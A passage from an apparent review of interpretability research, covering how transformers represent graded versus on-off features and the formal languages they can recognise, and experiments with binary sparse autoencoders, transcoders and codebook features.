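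Two follow-up studies of GPT-2 give evidence on whether plateaus are related to features. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested activation vectors built from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Unlike real activation vectors, these had no plateaus around them. Either the latents and their combinations differed from the features the model uses, or something other than features causes the plateaus.

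The other study, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), concerns Heimersheim and Mendel's second prediction, that changes along feature directions should have especially large effects. It compared autoencoder latent directions with an improved set of random directions. The latent directions had larger effects than the random ones for some autoencoders and smaller effects for others, and directions from autoencoders with fewer active latents had larger effects. Hänni and colleagues call plateaus weak evidence for error correction, and these mixed results do not strengthen that evidence.

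### What changes with graded inputs

Hänni and colleagues' theorems and Adler and Shavit's constructions cover only Boolean features, and both trained toy models used Boolean inputs. Graded values can make the shared neurons in the seven-neuron example compute ANDs incorrectly. If feature 1 has the value 3 and all others are off, neurons F and G both output 2, so the AND of features 1 and 2 appears to be true. If features 1 and 2 both have the value 0.6, F and G output only 0.2, less than the ½ that a false AND can produce with Boolean inputs. A bias of −1 separates one active feature from two only if all active features have about the same value.

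Negative values cause a different error, a missed AND. With Boolean inputs, other active features can only raise a neuron's output, so the value read out for a true AND never falls below 1. A signed feature with the value −1 can cancel one of the AND's two inputs in every neuron that receives all three, and those neurons then fail to detect the AND.

Error correction would also erase the differences between graded values, unless the staircase had finer steps. With $L$ levels, the errors have to be about $L$ times smaller. In the estimate above, the typical error is proportional to $d^{-3/4}$, so $L$ levels require about $L^{4/3}$ times as many neurons, or about six times as many for four levels.

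Neurons that square their totals avoid some of these problems. Hänni and colleagues use such neurons to motivate their proof for random layers, but only for Boolean inputs. Suppose that a neuron has random weights $w_i$ of +1 or −1 for features with values $x_i$. Multiplying its output by $w_1w_2$ and averaging over many neurons gives

$$\text{average of } w_1 w_2 \Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)^2 \approx 2\,x_1 x_2$$

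because all the other terms average to zero. This is twice the product of the two values, whether they are Boolean, graded or signed. The remaining noise does depend on the size of the other values, so a few strongly active features can still drown out the result.

Adler and Shavit's lower bound on the number of parameter bits still applies to graded features whose range includes 0 and 1, because a network that computes the chosen ANDs for all graded inputs also computes them for Boolean inputs.

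## What transformers can express with Boolean values and with counts

A layer that computes ANDs works on one token's vector and a fixed number of features. A language model must also check properties of a whole text, which can have any length, with one fixed set of weights. Theorists study such properties as formal languages, which are sets of strings, such as all strings of balanced brackets. A transformer recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. For some languages, attention only has to copy on-off values from one token to another. Others need counts, which attention can supply as graded values.

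### Programs with only Boolean values

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, define a small programming language called B-RASP, whose only variables are Boolean vectors with a 0 or 1 for each position in the string. A program starts with one vector per symbol, which marks where that symbol occurs. It computes new vectors by combining earlier ones position by position with AND, OR and NOT, as an MLP can, or by using an attention operation. For each position, the attention operation selects one other position that meets a condition, such as the position of the nearest earlier `a`, and copies a Boolean value from there. If no position meets the condition, the operation returns a default value.

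One of their programs checks whether brackets are balanced and nested at most two deep. It finds all adjacent pairs `()`, then checks that the leftover brackets alternate between opening and closing. The table shows the program's steps on the string `(()())`.

| Boolean vector | `(` | `(` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous symbol is `(` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next symbol is `)` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
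| Part of an adjacent pair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nearest earlier leftover is `(` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest later leftover is `)` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bracket has a match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first bracket is not in an adjacent pair, but it has a match because it is an opening bracket and the next leftover bracket is a closing one. The last bracket has a match because the leftover bracket before it is an opening one. A final attention operation checks the bottom row for a 0, and the program accepts the string because there is none. The program rejects `((()))`, which is balanced but too deep, because two opening brackets are left over in a row. A similar program exists for any other fixed depth, but no single B-RASP program works for every depth.

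Yang, Chiang and Angluin prove that B-RASP programs recognise exactly the same languages as masked hard-attention transformers. In hard attention, a head gives all its attention to the position with the highest score. Masking restricts the head to positions on one side of the current one.

These are the star-free languages, which can be built from single symbols using union (strings in either set), concatenation (a string from one set followed by a string from another) and complement (all strings outside a set). The star, which repeats a pattern any number of times, is not allowed. Some repeating patterns are still star-free. For example, the strings `ab`, `abab`, `ababab` and so on are exactly the non-empty strings that don't start with `b`, don't end with `a` and never contain `aa` or `bb`. The strings that consist of an even number of `a`s do not form a star-free language, because recognising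 them requires counting in twos.

Boolean values are enough here because hard attention never averages. With a two-symbol alphabet, only two different activation vectors can enter the first layer. A hard head adds a copy of one earlier vector, or nothing if there is no earlier position, so at most six different vectors can come out. The number grows with each layer but not with the length of the text, so a fixed set of Boolean vectors can record which activation vector each position has, even if that vector's entries look graded.

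The theorem assumes that no position attends to itself and that the model has no information about positions beyond the masking. Adding periodic position information lets the model recognise strings of only `a`s that have even length, because it can check whether the last position is even. The model still can't determine parity, meaning whether a mixed string of `a`s and `b`s contains an odd or even number of `b`s. Yang, Chiang and Angluin also say that their results do not apply to softmax attention, which real models use. They treat hard attention as a step towards understanding it, partly because trained heads often focus on very few positions.

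### Counts as averages

Softmax attention can average over many tokens, so a head can represent three opening brackets among eight tokens as 3/8. The bracket circuit in Gao and colleagues' model failed on long lists because it compared such a fraction with a fixed threshold. Comparing two fractions computed at the same position avoids this problem because they have the same denominator, so the larger fraction always has the larger count.

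In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) base a second language, C-RASP, on this. It has Boolean vectors and count vectors, which hold a whole number at each position. At each position, the counting operation gives the number of positions so far, including the current one, where a Boolean vector is 1. Programs can add, subtract and compare counts, and every comparison produces a new Boolean vector. The table shows their program for balanced brackets on the string `())(`.

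| Vector | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More closing than opening | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At the end, the program accepts only if the first two counts are equal and the number of violations is zero. Here the counts are equal, but the third position is a violation, so it rejects the string. The program works for any depth of nesting.

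C-RASP programs can express the same languages as the formulas of a counting logic, in which $\#[P]$ stands for the number of positions so far where $P$ is true. A string of `a`s and `b`s has a majority of `a`s if $\#[b] < \#[a]$ at its last position. If $L$ marks opening brackets and $R$ marks closing ones, the formula for balanced brackets is

$$\#[L] = \#[R] \;\wedge\; \#\big[\,\#[R] > \#[L]\,\big] = 0$$

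Yang and Chiang convert every such formula into a softmax transformer. The number of layers is at most the depth to which counts are nested in the formula, which is one for majority and two for balanced brackets.

The transformer stores truth values in the sign code, as $(-1, 1)$ for true and $(1, -1)$ for false, and stores counts as graded values. A marker at the start of the string adds one token to each average, so a count $C$ after $i$ symbols becomes the pair $-C/(i+1)$ and $C/(i+1)$. The opposite signs keep the mean at zero for layer normalisation, as with the paired codes described earlier.

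Comparing counts is the difficult step because the stored gap between them shrinks as the sequence grows. Two counts that differ by 1 are stored 0.1 apart after 9 symbols but only 0.001 apart after 999. A ramp built from ReLU neurons has a fixed slope, so it can't turn arbitrarily small gaps into exact truth values. Layer normalisation can help because it enlarges small values. In Yang and Chiang's construction, comparisons may overwrite the stored counts, but they preserve the Boolean values.

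Counting does not seem to be able to express everything that Boolean programs can. A B-RASP program can easily check whether a string contains `aa`, but Yang and Chiang doubt that their counting logic can. A count over all earlier positions does not determine which symbol came immediately before the current one.

### What limited precision takes away

The translation from C-RASP assumes exact fractions, but real models store numbers with a fixed number of bits. In the standard 16-bit half-precision format, numbers just above one half are about 0.0005 apart. The fractions 5,000/10,000 and 5,001/10,000 both round to 0.5, so the model cannot distinguish the two counts.

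*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) shows that softmax attention with fixed precision can recognise exactly what can be expressed in a logic with AND, OR, NOT and an operator meaning "this was true at some earlier position". The result assumes, as in the hard-attention theorem, that no position attends to itself and that the model has no position information. This logic can express less than either C-RASP or B-RASP.

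The model loses most of its ability to count because equal attention gives each of $n$ tokens a weight of $1/n$, which can become too small to store. Suppose the smallest positive number is 1/8 and smaller weights round down to zero. A head can then attend equally to eight tokens, but with nine, every weight rounds to zero. Every attention output is therefore a sum of a limited number of nonzero terms. The model can still count up to a fixed limit, but it can't compare two counts that grow without limit. For example, it can tell that a text contains at least two opening brackets by checking whether some opening bracket has another one before it.

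Even the "earlier" operator needs a way to deal with vanishing weights. In Li and Cotterell's example, a head can attend to only one token at a time, and the model must record whether a property $P$ was true earlier.

| Value at each position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head looks for an earlier $P$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $P$ AND the first head's output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
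| Second head looks for an earlier 1 in the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First head OR second head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From position 4 onwards, two earlier positions have property $P$, so the first head's weights vanish and it wrongly outputs 0. The AND marks only position 3, so the second head has only one token to attend to and its weights do not vanish. The OR of the two heads is correct everywhere. A transformer with limited precision can therefore preserve a Boolean value in a text of any length, although it loses the underlying count.

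Li and Cotterell tested their theorem on small transformers with five layers and activation vectors of 64 entries. They trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They ran each task 15 times with different random seeds and learning rates. The table gives the accuracy of the best run for some of the tasks.

| Task | Star-free | "Earlier" operator is enough | Best accuracy |
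|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with `b` | yes | yes | 100% |
| Contains `a` and, later, `b` | yes | yes | 100% |
| Ends with `b` | yes | no | 64.8% |
| `ab` repeated | yes | no | 87.7% |
| Brackets at most two deep | yes | no | 83.4% |
| Some `a`s, then equally many `b`s | no | no | 83.3% |
| Even number of `b`s | no | no | 52.1% |

The best transformer runs were perfect on every task within the logic and only on those. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one symbol at a time, reached 100 per cent on every task, so the training data contained enough information to learn them all.

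Limited precision can't have caused these failures, despite the striking agreement. The models used 32-bit numbers, which let a head attend equally to all 500 positions without its attention weights rounding to zero. At these lengths, parameters that let a model compare counts exist in principle, but training did not find them.

### Categories and numbers in Tracr

B-RASP and C-RASP are mainly tools for proofs. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs in RASP, the language B-RASP and C-RASP build on, into actual transformer weights. The user declares each variable as either categorical or numerical. A categorical variable is a group of binary features, one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the others. A numerical variable is a graded feature, stored as a number in a single dimension.

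| Operation | Categorical | Numerical |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which tokens to attend to | yes | no |
| Copying a value from one token | yes | yes |
| Averaging over several tokens | no | yes |
| Computing a function in an MLP | lookup table | piecewise linear approximation |

Categories can't be averaged, because the average of "red" and "blue" is half of each, which is not a possible value. The restriction on choosing tokens applies to Tracr but not to transformers in general, since the bracket circuit used a graded depth value as a query.

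One of the compiled programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are `x`. For the text `xacx`, an MLP first writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into a numerical variable. At each position, an attention head then averages the values so far, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The MLP's values have only two states, but they have to be in a numerical variable because the head averages them.

Tracr can also recover a whole number from an average. A head attends equally to $w$ chosen tokens and the marker at the start of the text, and its value is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere. It outputs $x = 1/(1+w)$, from which an MLP computes $w = 1/x - 1$. With three chosen tokens, $x$ is 1/4, so the MLP outputs 3. The sorting program uses this to count how many numbers are smaller than the current one, which gives the number's place in the sorted list. The next head has to match that place with a position, so Tracr converts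 the count to a categorical variable. The conversion is possible because Tracr fixes a maximum text length in advance, which limits the number of possible counts.

Logic is harder to implement with attention scores than with MLP neurons. Suppose a token's score rises by 1 for each of two conditions it meets. Tracr multiplies scores by 100, so tokens that meet both conditions get almost all the attention, which implements AND. For OR, tokens that meet one condition should get as much attention as tokens that meet both, but the tokens that meet both score higher. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no other choice of attention weights solves this problem if the two conditions depend on separate variables. An MLP can first combine the variables into one, but the combined variable needs a dimension for every pair of values, so combining a variable with 10 values and one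 with 20 takes 200 dimensions.

Their program for several kinds of bracket shows a limit of counting. For each kind, it computes a balance, the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones, and requires that no balance ever be negative and that all be zero at the end. The string `([)]` meets these conditions although its pairs cross. To reject it, a program must track which kind of bracket opened last. Yang and Chiang's counting logic also seems unable to express this.

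### What training finds

A compiler or a proof shows that suitable weights exist without showing that training will find them. Researchers test whether training does so by training a model on short strings and checking whether it succeeds on longer ones, an ability called length generalisation. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) summarises work by Huang and colleagues, who proposed using C-RASP to predict on which tasks transformers will generalise this way. They proved that an idealised learner generalises to longer strings on tasks that C-RASP can express, and found the same pattern in transformers trained in the ordinary way.

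Proofs that transformers generalize to longer strings assume a learner that differs from ordinary training. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a learner that chooses among finite-precision transformers, must fit the training data perfectly and prefers simple models. As the training strings get longer, this learner is guaranteed to settle on one algorithm for all lengths, but the proofs don't establish how long the strings have to be.

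Hard-attention models are worse predictors of what transformers learn. In the flip-flop task, a model has to report the most recently written bit. A B-RASP program can do this with one attention operation that finds the nearest earlier write instruction, yet trained transformers keep making occasional errors. Huang and colleagues' theory accounts for these errors because C-RASP cannot express the task, even with some position information. With softmax, the most recent write instruction has to receive almost all the attention, even as the number of older ones grows. Tasks of this kind require larger weights or larger models as texts get longer, which makes them harder for a learner that prefers simple solutions.

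A later experiment in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) supports the prediction. It trained transformers on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The transformers kept high accuracy at the longer lengths on regular languages within C-RASP, but their accuracy fell steadily as the strings grew on regular languages outside it. The pattern held across random seeds.

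Li and Cotterell's results do not fit this prediction. C-RASP can express equal numbers of `a`s and `b`s in the right order. It can also express `ab` repeated and brackets at most two deep, by requiring that the difference between two counts never exceed 1 or 2, respectively. Yet none of their runs was perfect on any of these tasks. Their test was harder, though. Their longest test strings were more than 12 times as long as the longest training strings, compared with 2.5 times in the 2026 experiment. They also required perfect accuracy, and in the task with equal numbers, the strings to be rejected had only one `a` or `b` too few. In a string of 500 symbols, a model must detect a difference of about 0.002 between two fractions, far smaller than any in its training data. Their models also had no start marker, which Yang and Chiang's construction uses.

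Another exception is a family of restricted parity tasks, one for each number $k$, noted in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), which calls C-RASP the most predictive framework known to its authors. C-RASP can express every task in the family, but in experiments transformers did not generalise to longer strings even for small $k$. One explanation is that they would need an astronomically large sample to do so.

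*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) gives theoretical support for that explanation. It proves that no algorithm can learn length-generalising transformers in general, and that for one restricted class any algorithm must train on exponentially long strings. It also notes that models generalise only partially even in controlled experiments, although they are large and precise enough to express the correct solution. If a task can be expressed in C-RASP, that is therefore useful evidence that a transformer can learn it, but it does not guarantee that the transformer will do so at realistic training lengths.

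A model can be highly accurate without having learned clean Boolean features. Li and Cotterell trained small transformer language models on three languages for which a machine with two or three states can determine the permitted next symbols. They also trained a linear probe to read the machine's current state from the models' activations. For the two languages that the models learned perfectly, the states were linearly separable. For the third, which the "earlier" operator can't express, the best model chose a permitted symbol 98.3 per cent of the time. But its activations mixed the states together, and even a nonlinear probe could not identify them perfectly.

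## Forcing features to be on or off

Small transformers can predict well without storing clean Boolean states, so we can't tell from proofs about Boolean programs whether trained models use binary features. A more direct approach is to force features to be on or off, as Gao and colleagues did with the nodes of small circuits, and measure how much worse the model performs.

### Weak activations are harder to interpret

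Many SAE latents have a clear meaning only when strongly active. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent for Arabic script. When its value was above 5, 98 per cent of the tokens were Arabic, compared with only 25 per cent when it was barely active. A blinded annotator also scored a sample of latents at different activation strengths, and the stronger activations fitted the proposed meanings better. Someone who looks only at a latent's strongest examples would miss the weaker ones that fit less well.

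A latent may activate weakly because it has a second, unrelated meaning, or because its direction is slightly off, as Bricken and colleagues suggest. Suppose the true Arabic feature has direction $d$, an unrelated feature has direction $e$ at right angles to it, and the latent reads along $0.98d + 0.2e$. An Arabic token with value 8 then gives a reading of 7.84, while a token with only the unrelated feature, at value 3, gives a weak reading of 0.6 that has nothing to do with Arabic.

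The latent's strength may also indicate how likely a token is to be Arabic. Arabic makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but a token on which the latent is barely active is about 190 times as likely as average to be Arabic. A model could use a weak activation as weak evidence of Arabic and a strong one as near certainty. In that case the latent is graded, and forcing it to be on or off removes information.

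Quirke and colleagues worry that an autoencoder can encode information in these strengths that no description of the latent includes. One of their latents was active in Python docstrings in the top 70% of its range, and in many kinds of ordinary text below that.

### Binary transcoders

Their remedy adds one step to a TopK autoencoder. After TopK keeps the $k$ largest latent values, the new step replaces every positive value with 1 and leaves the others at 0. Each latent then adds either one fixed vector or nothing to the output, whereas a continuous latent can add any positive multiple of its direction.

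The step makes training harder because a small change in a weight almost never turns a 0 into a 1, so the gradient is almost always zero. Quirke and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator. The network computes its output with the real step, but the gradient is calculated as if the step were a sigmoid, the smooth curve $1/(1 + e^{-a})$. The sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 at $a = 0$ and about 0.007 at $a = 5$, so latents close to the threshold get the largest adjustments.

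Most of their experiments use transcoders instead of autoencoders. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts a layer's output from its input, here for an MLP. Their version has an additional linear path around the latents:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{Binarise}\big[\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big] + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted output. The path through $W_{\text{skip}}$ stays continuous, so graded information can bypass the latents wherever a linear map can carry it. So even a perfect binary transcoder of this kind would not show that the MLP's output does not depend on magnitudes.

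Quirke and colleagues trained binary and continuous transcoders on two small open language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. For the smaller model, they also trained ordinary autoencoders, varied $k$ from 16 to 128 and repeated each run with three random seeds. Binary autoencoders collapsed almost completely under Adam, the usual optimiser, so the researchers used a different optimiser for them. The binary and continuous autoencoders therefore differ in both feature type and optimiser.

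### How the scoring works

To measure interpretability, Quirke and colleagues took 100 latents from each of four layers. For each latent, they gave the language model Llama 3.1 a set of 40 passages in which the latent was active and had it write a short explanation of the latent. The model then used the explanation to classify 50 new passages in which the latent was active and 50 random passages in which it was not. It judged whole passages in the detection test and a highlighted token in the fuzzing test.

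The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true positives}}{2 \times \text{true positives} + \text{false positives} + \text{false negatives}}$$

If Llama classifies 45 of the 50 active passages correctly and 5 of the others incorrectly, the score is $90/(90 + 5 + 5) = 0.9$.

These scores can be too high. One binary latent got a perfect score with the explanation that it responds to "search" and related words, but it was inactive at several other occurrences of the same words. The random passages contained too few such cases to reveal the problem. Scores for continuous latents have a similar weakness.

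### Better latents on average, but not for a typical activation

When each latent counted equally, binary transcoders in SmolLM2-135M matched or beat continuous ones on the fuzzing test in every layer and at every $k$. But when Quirke and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder, the binary ones raised the language model's next-token prediction loss more than the continuous ones did.

Weighting latents by how frequently they were active often reversed the advantage in interpretability. Some binary latents were active on a very large share of tokens and had no clear meaning. In layer 9, the most frequent one was active on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous latent was active on more than a tenth.

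Weighting latents by how often they are active can change the average score substantially. Suppose nine latents are each active on 0.1 per cent of tokens and score 0.9, and a tenth is active on 50 per cent and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.86, but the weighted average is about 0.51. The plain average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from the list, while the weighted average reflects the latents likely to be active on a given token, which is more useful for explaining what the model did with that token.

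Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information in weak activations moved into the frequent latents. This could happen if, for example, many continuous latents take values between 2 and 6 and binarisation fixes each at 4. Errors of up to 2 would then remain on most tokens, in many directions. A latent that reduces these errors on average would be active very often, on tokens with no topic in common.

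The uninterpretable latents do affect the model's output. Quirke and colleagues sorted the latents of one binary transcoder by interpretability score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations, and removed one group at a time. The groups had about the same effect on the loss, except for the two most interpretable, which had a larger effect.

They cannot recommend binary coders for most purposes, and they suspect that some mixing of meanings is impossible to remove. Results from their own larger model count against this, since binary transcoders had higher scores there even with weighting.

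| Score in SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.70 | 0.67 |

These figures come from a single run and may not replicate, but they make it hard to treat the reversal in the smaller model as a general rule. A latent that is frequently active may also still be meaningful. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues against dismissing dense latents, which it defines as those active on more than a tenth of tokens.

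### What a simple classifier can read

Quirke and colleagues also ran a sparse-probing test, which trains simple classifiers to recognise concepts from a few latents. They tested the transcoders before and after fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that adjusts the transcoder to keep the language model's predictions close to the originals when the transcoder is in place. A third type, the Gumbel version, is also binary. It divides the latents into $k$ groups, switches on the largest in each group, and uses a different approximation of the gradient during training. The table gives the scores for SmolLM2-135M.

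| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary, Gumbel | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

In Quirke and colleagues' table, binary transcoders were already ahead of continuous ones in three of the four layers before fine-tuning, and were behind in layer 0 both before and after. Fine-tuning changed little. This conflicts with their text, which has binary transcoders doing worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. The Gumbel version was not behind in layer 0, so on-off values can't fully explain the binary transcoders' deficit there.

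Binary latents may do well here because the test only requires detecting whether a concept is present, which a classifier might do without knowing activation strengths. The same latents could still preserve the rest of the activation vector poorly, which would be consistent with the higher loss.

### A penalty on latents that are often active

If frequent latents spoil binary codes, one can penalise them during training. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, do this. Their autoencoder sets a latent to 1 if its weighted sum is at least zero and to 0 otherwise, without limiting how many can be active at once. The training penalty depends on $p_i$, the share of vectors in a batch for which latent $i$ is on:

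$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A latent that is on for 1 per cent of the vectors adds about 0.07 to the penalty, and one that is on for half of them adds 0.5. A second penalty discourages latents from switching on and off together. Cho and colleagues trained these autoencoders on two small Llama models and report that none of the resulting latents were dense. The table compares them with TopK autoencoders that had the same number of latents. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a description of each latent and then judged whether new tokens fit it. The score is the share of tokens it judged to fit.

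| Model and layer | Active latents, TopK | Active latents, binary | Score, TopK | Score, binary | Error, TopK | Error, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, 5 | 3,531 | 3,012 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 9 | 3,179 | 4,675 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 11 | 3,417 | 5,464 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 14 | 2,702 | 6,120 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
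| Llama 3.2-3B, 20 | 3,234 | 9,308 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The binary autoencoder had the most active latents of all the designs tested in four of the five layers, but its average score was below TopK's in every layer. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to its also finding complex features that are hard to put into words. They add that its average becomes the highest once they discard some of its low-scoring latents, but discarding low scores raises any method's average. Its reconstruction error was higher than TopK's in all five layers, though Cho and colleagues see no significant difference. In layer 14, the error was more than 1,000 times that of an ordinary ReLU autoencoder, although that autoencoder's latents scored only about 0.2.

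The scoring method needs a strength for each active latent, which a binary code doesn't provide. Cho and colleagues substitute a quantity they call burstiness, which for an active latent equals $\log_2(1 - p_i)$. A latent that is on 1 per cent of the time gets −0.01, and one that is on half the time gets −1. Burstiness ranks rare latents above common ones, but it doesn't restore the lost strength, because it is the same at every token where a given latent is active. Since the evaluation uses the highest-ranked latents at each token, it would seldom include a frequent latent.

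Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring how much is lost when features have no magnitude. They combine several on-off values into one number before decoding, so two bits give the levels 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The number of directions in the decoder stays the same.

| Bits per direction | Levels | Reconstruction error | Active latents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 0.36 |
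| 2 | 4 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 0.38 |

Going from two levels to four removed 30 per cent of the error, and going from four to sixteen removed only another 10 per cent of the original error. Part of this improvement may come from the encoder's size, which also grows with the number of bits.

The number of active latents fell by almost half. In Cho and colleagues' explanation, a binary autoencoder has to split a continuous attribute, such as a colour value, across several on-off latents, and the extra bits merge these into one. Some of the many latents in the earlier comparison may therefore represent different levels of the same feature.

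### Retraining the model around on-off codes

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) changes the language model itself, which the experiments so far left unchanged. It adds a layer containing a list of vectors, called codes, after each attention head or MLP. For each incoming vector, the layer finds the $k$ codes most similar to it in direction and outputs their unweighted sum. Each code is either in the sum or not, and the length of the incoming vector has no effect. The residual stream remains continuous because the codes only restrict what each head or MLP adds to it.

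They then continued training the whole model on its usual task. For a model with 410 million parameters trained on Wikipedia text, codes on the attention heads with $k = 8$ raised the loss from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same as the 2.72 of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With $k = 64$, the loss was 2.55. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, codes on the MLP with $k = 100$ did not raise the loss.

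Tamkin and colleagues found that a small transformer became less accurate on an artificial task when very few codes could be active. They trained it on sequences from a machine with 100 states, each of which allows only ten next states. The original model predicted an allowed next state 97 per cent of the time. With one code active in each attention head and MLP, this fell to 64 per cent, and it took 128 active codes to bring it back to 96 per cent.

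The model with single codes was the easiest to interpret. Some of its codes identified individual states with an average precision of 97 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the best-matching neurons. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the state codes in the MLPs with those of another state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to that state. These on-off codes therefore control behaviour, at least in a model trained to use them.

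The adaptation seems to matter a lot. In preliminary experiments, Tamkin and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only the codes to rebuild its vectors, and the results were much worse. So a network can learn to work with on-off codes without having used them before.

Training with on-off units doesn't guarantee that each has one meaning either. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single binary neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty when A is present, but three tokens are equally likely otherwise, so its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on for both A and B, two tokens are always equally likely, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training on next-token loss therefore favours the neuron with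 two meanings.

### Strength as a cost in bits

One can also keep the strengths and count what they cost. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an autoencoder as a way to send activation vectors to someone else in as few bits as possible. If $L_0$ latents out of $D$ are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, the message takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

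bits, because the sender has to say which latents are active and how strongly. For an existing autoencoder on GPT-2, they use $L_0 = 65$ and $D = 25{,}000$. They round each strength to 8 bits, of which one would be the sign. Since the latents are never negative, $B$ is 7, and the total is 1,405 bits per token.

Of these, $65 \times 7 = 455$ bits encode the latents' strengths and about 950 encode which latents are active. A binary code with the same latents wouldn't need the 455 bits, so it could have up to 96 active latents instead of 65 without being longer. The calculation assumes 7 bits per strength, so it doesn't show how many levels GPT-2 uses.

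The formula also exposes a way in which a binary code can succeed without removing any magnitude. Seven bits distinguish 128 levels. Suppose one replaces each latent with 128 binary latents, one for each level. There are now $128D$ latents, and naming an active one takes

$$\log_2(128D) = 7 + \log_2 D$$

bits, exactly as before. Each latent is on or off, but the strength has survived as the latent's identity. A large enough binary dictionary can always do this, which is why the number of latents matters when comparing binary with continuous codes.

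Binarising a trained autoencoder's latents is also useful for measurement alone. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, count a latent in a vision model as on when it exceeds its own mean activation. They then score the latent by how much the images that switch it on have in common, judged by which other latents are on. The threshold discards weak activations without explaining them, and the vision model never has to run on the binary values.

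### On-off behaviour that nobody forced

The best evidence for discrete features comes from an experiment that let feature strengths vary freely. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Dora-VAE, a network that compresses a three-dimensional object into a set of vectors and reconstructs the object from them. They trained an ordinary autoencoder with 512 continuous latents on vectors from 53,000 objects. About eight latents were active for each vector.

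Many latents represented position. A typical one was active for points in one region or in several stripes along an axis, although three graded features, one for each axis, could in principle represent position. When Miao and colleagues gradually removed one such latent, parts of the object vanished and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding along the axis. Replacing one position latent with another moved parts to the second latent's region and kept their shape.

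For a larger test, they chose 16 latents for each object and reduced each one from its original value to zero in steps of 5 per cent, which made about 848,000 removals in all. At each step they measured the error in the reconstructed object. The error typically changed little at first, rose quickly around a transition point and then levelled off. It would tend to rise steadily if the decoder responded in proportion to a latent's value. Removals with a larger total effect had sharper transitions.

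A binary feature would be expected to behave this way, since small changes to a value in the "on" range hardly matter. The evidence covers only values between zero and the original, so it doesn't show the effect of larger values. The type of output may also contribute, because the decoder predicts whether each point in space belongs to the object, and a yes-or-no decision can turn a smooth internal change into a sudden change in the output.

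Miao and colleagues propose that training itself produces discrete states. Small changes in value near the transition point have a large effect on the error, so training pushes values away from that point until they are clearly on or clearly off. They have yet to test this in toy models, and call for checks on text and other kinds of data. The stable regions in language models described earlier look similar, but those experiments moved whole activation vectors instead of single latents.

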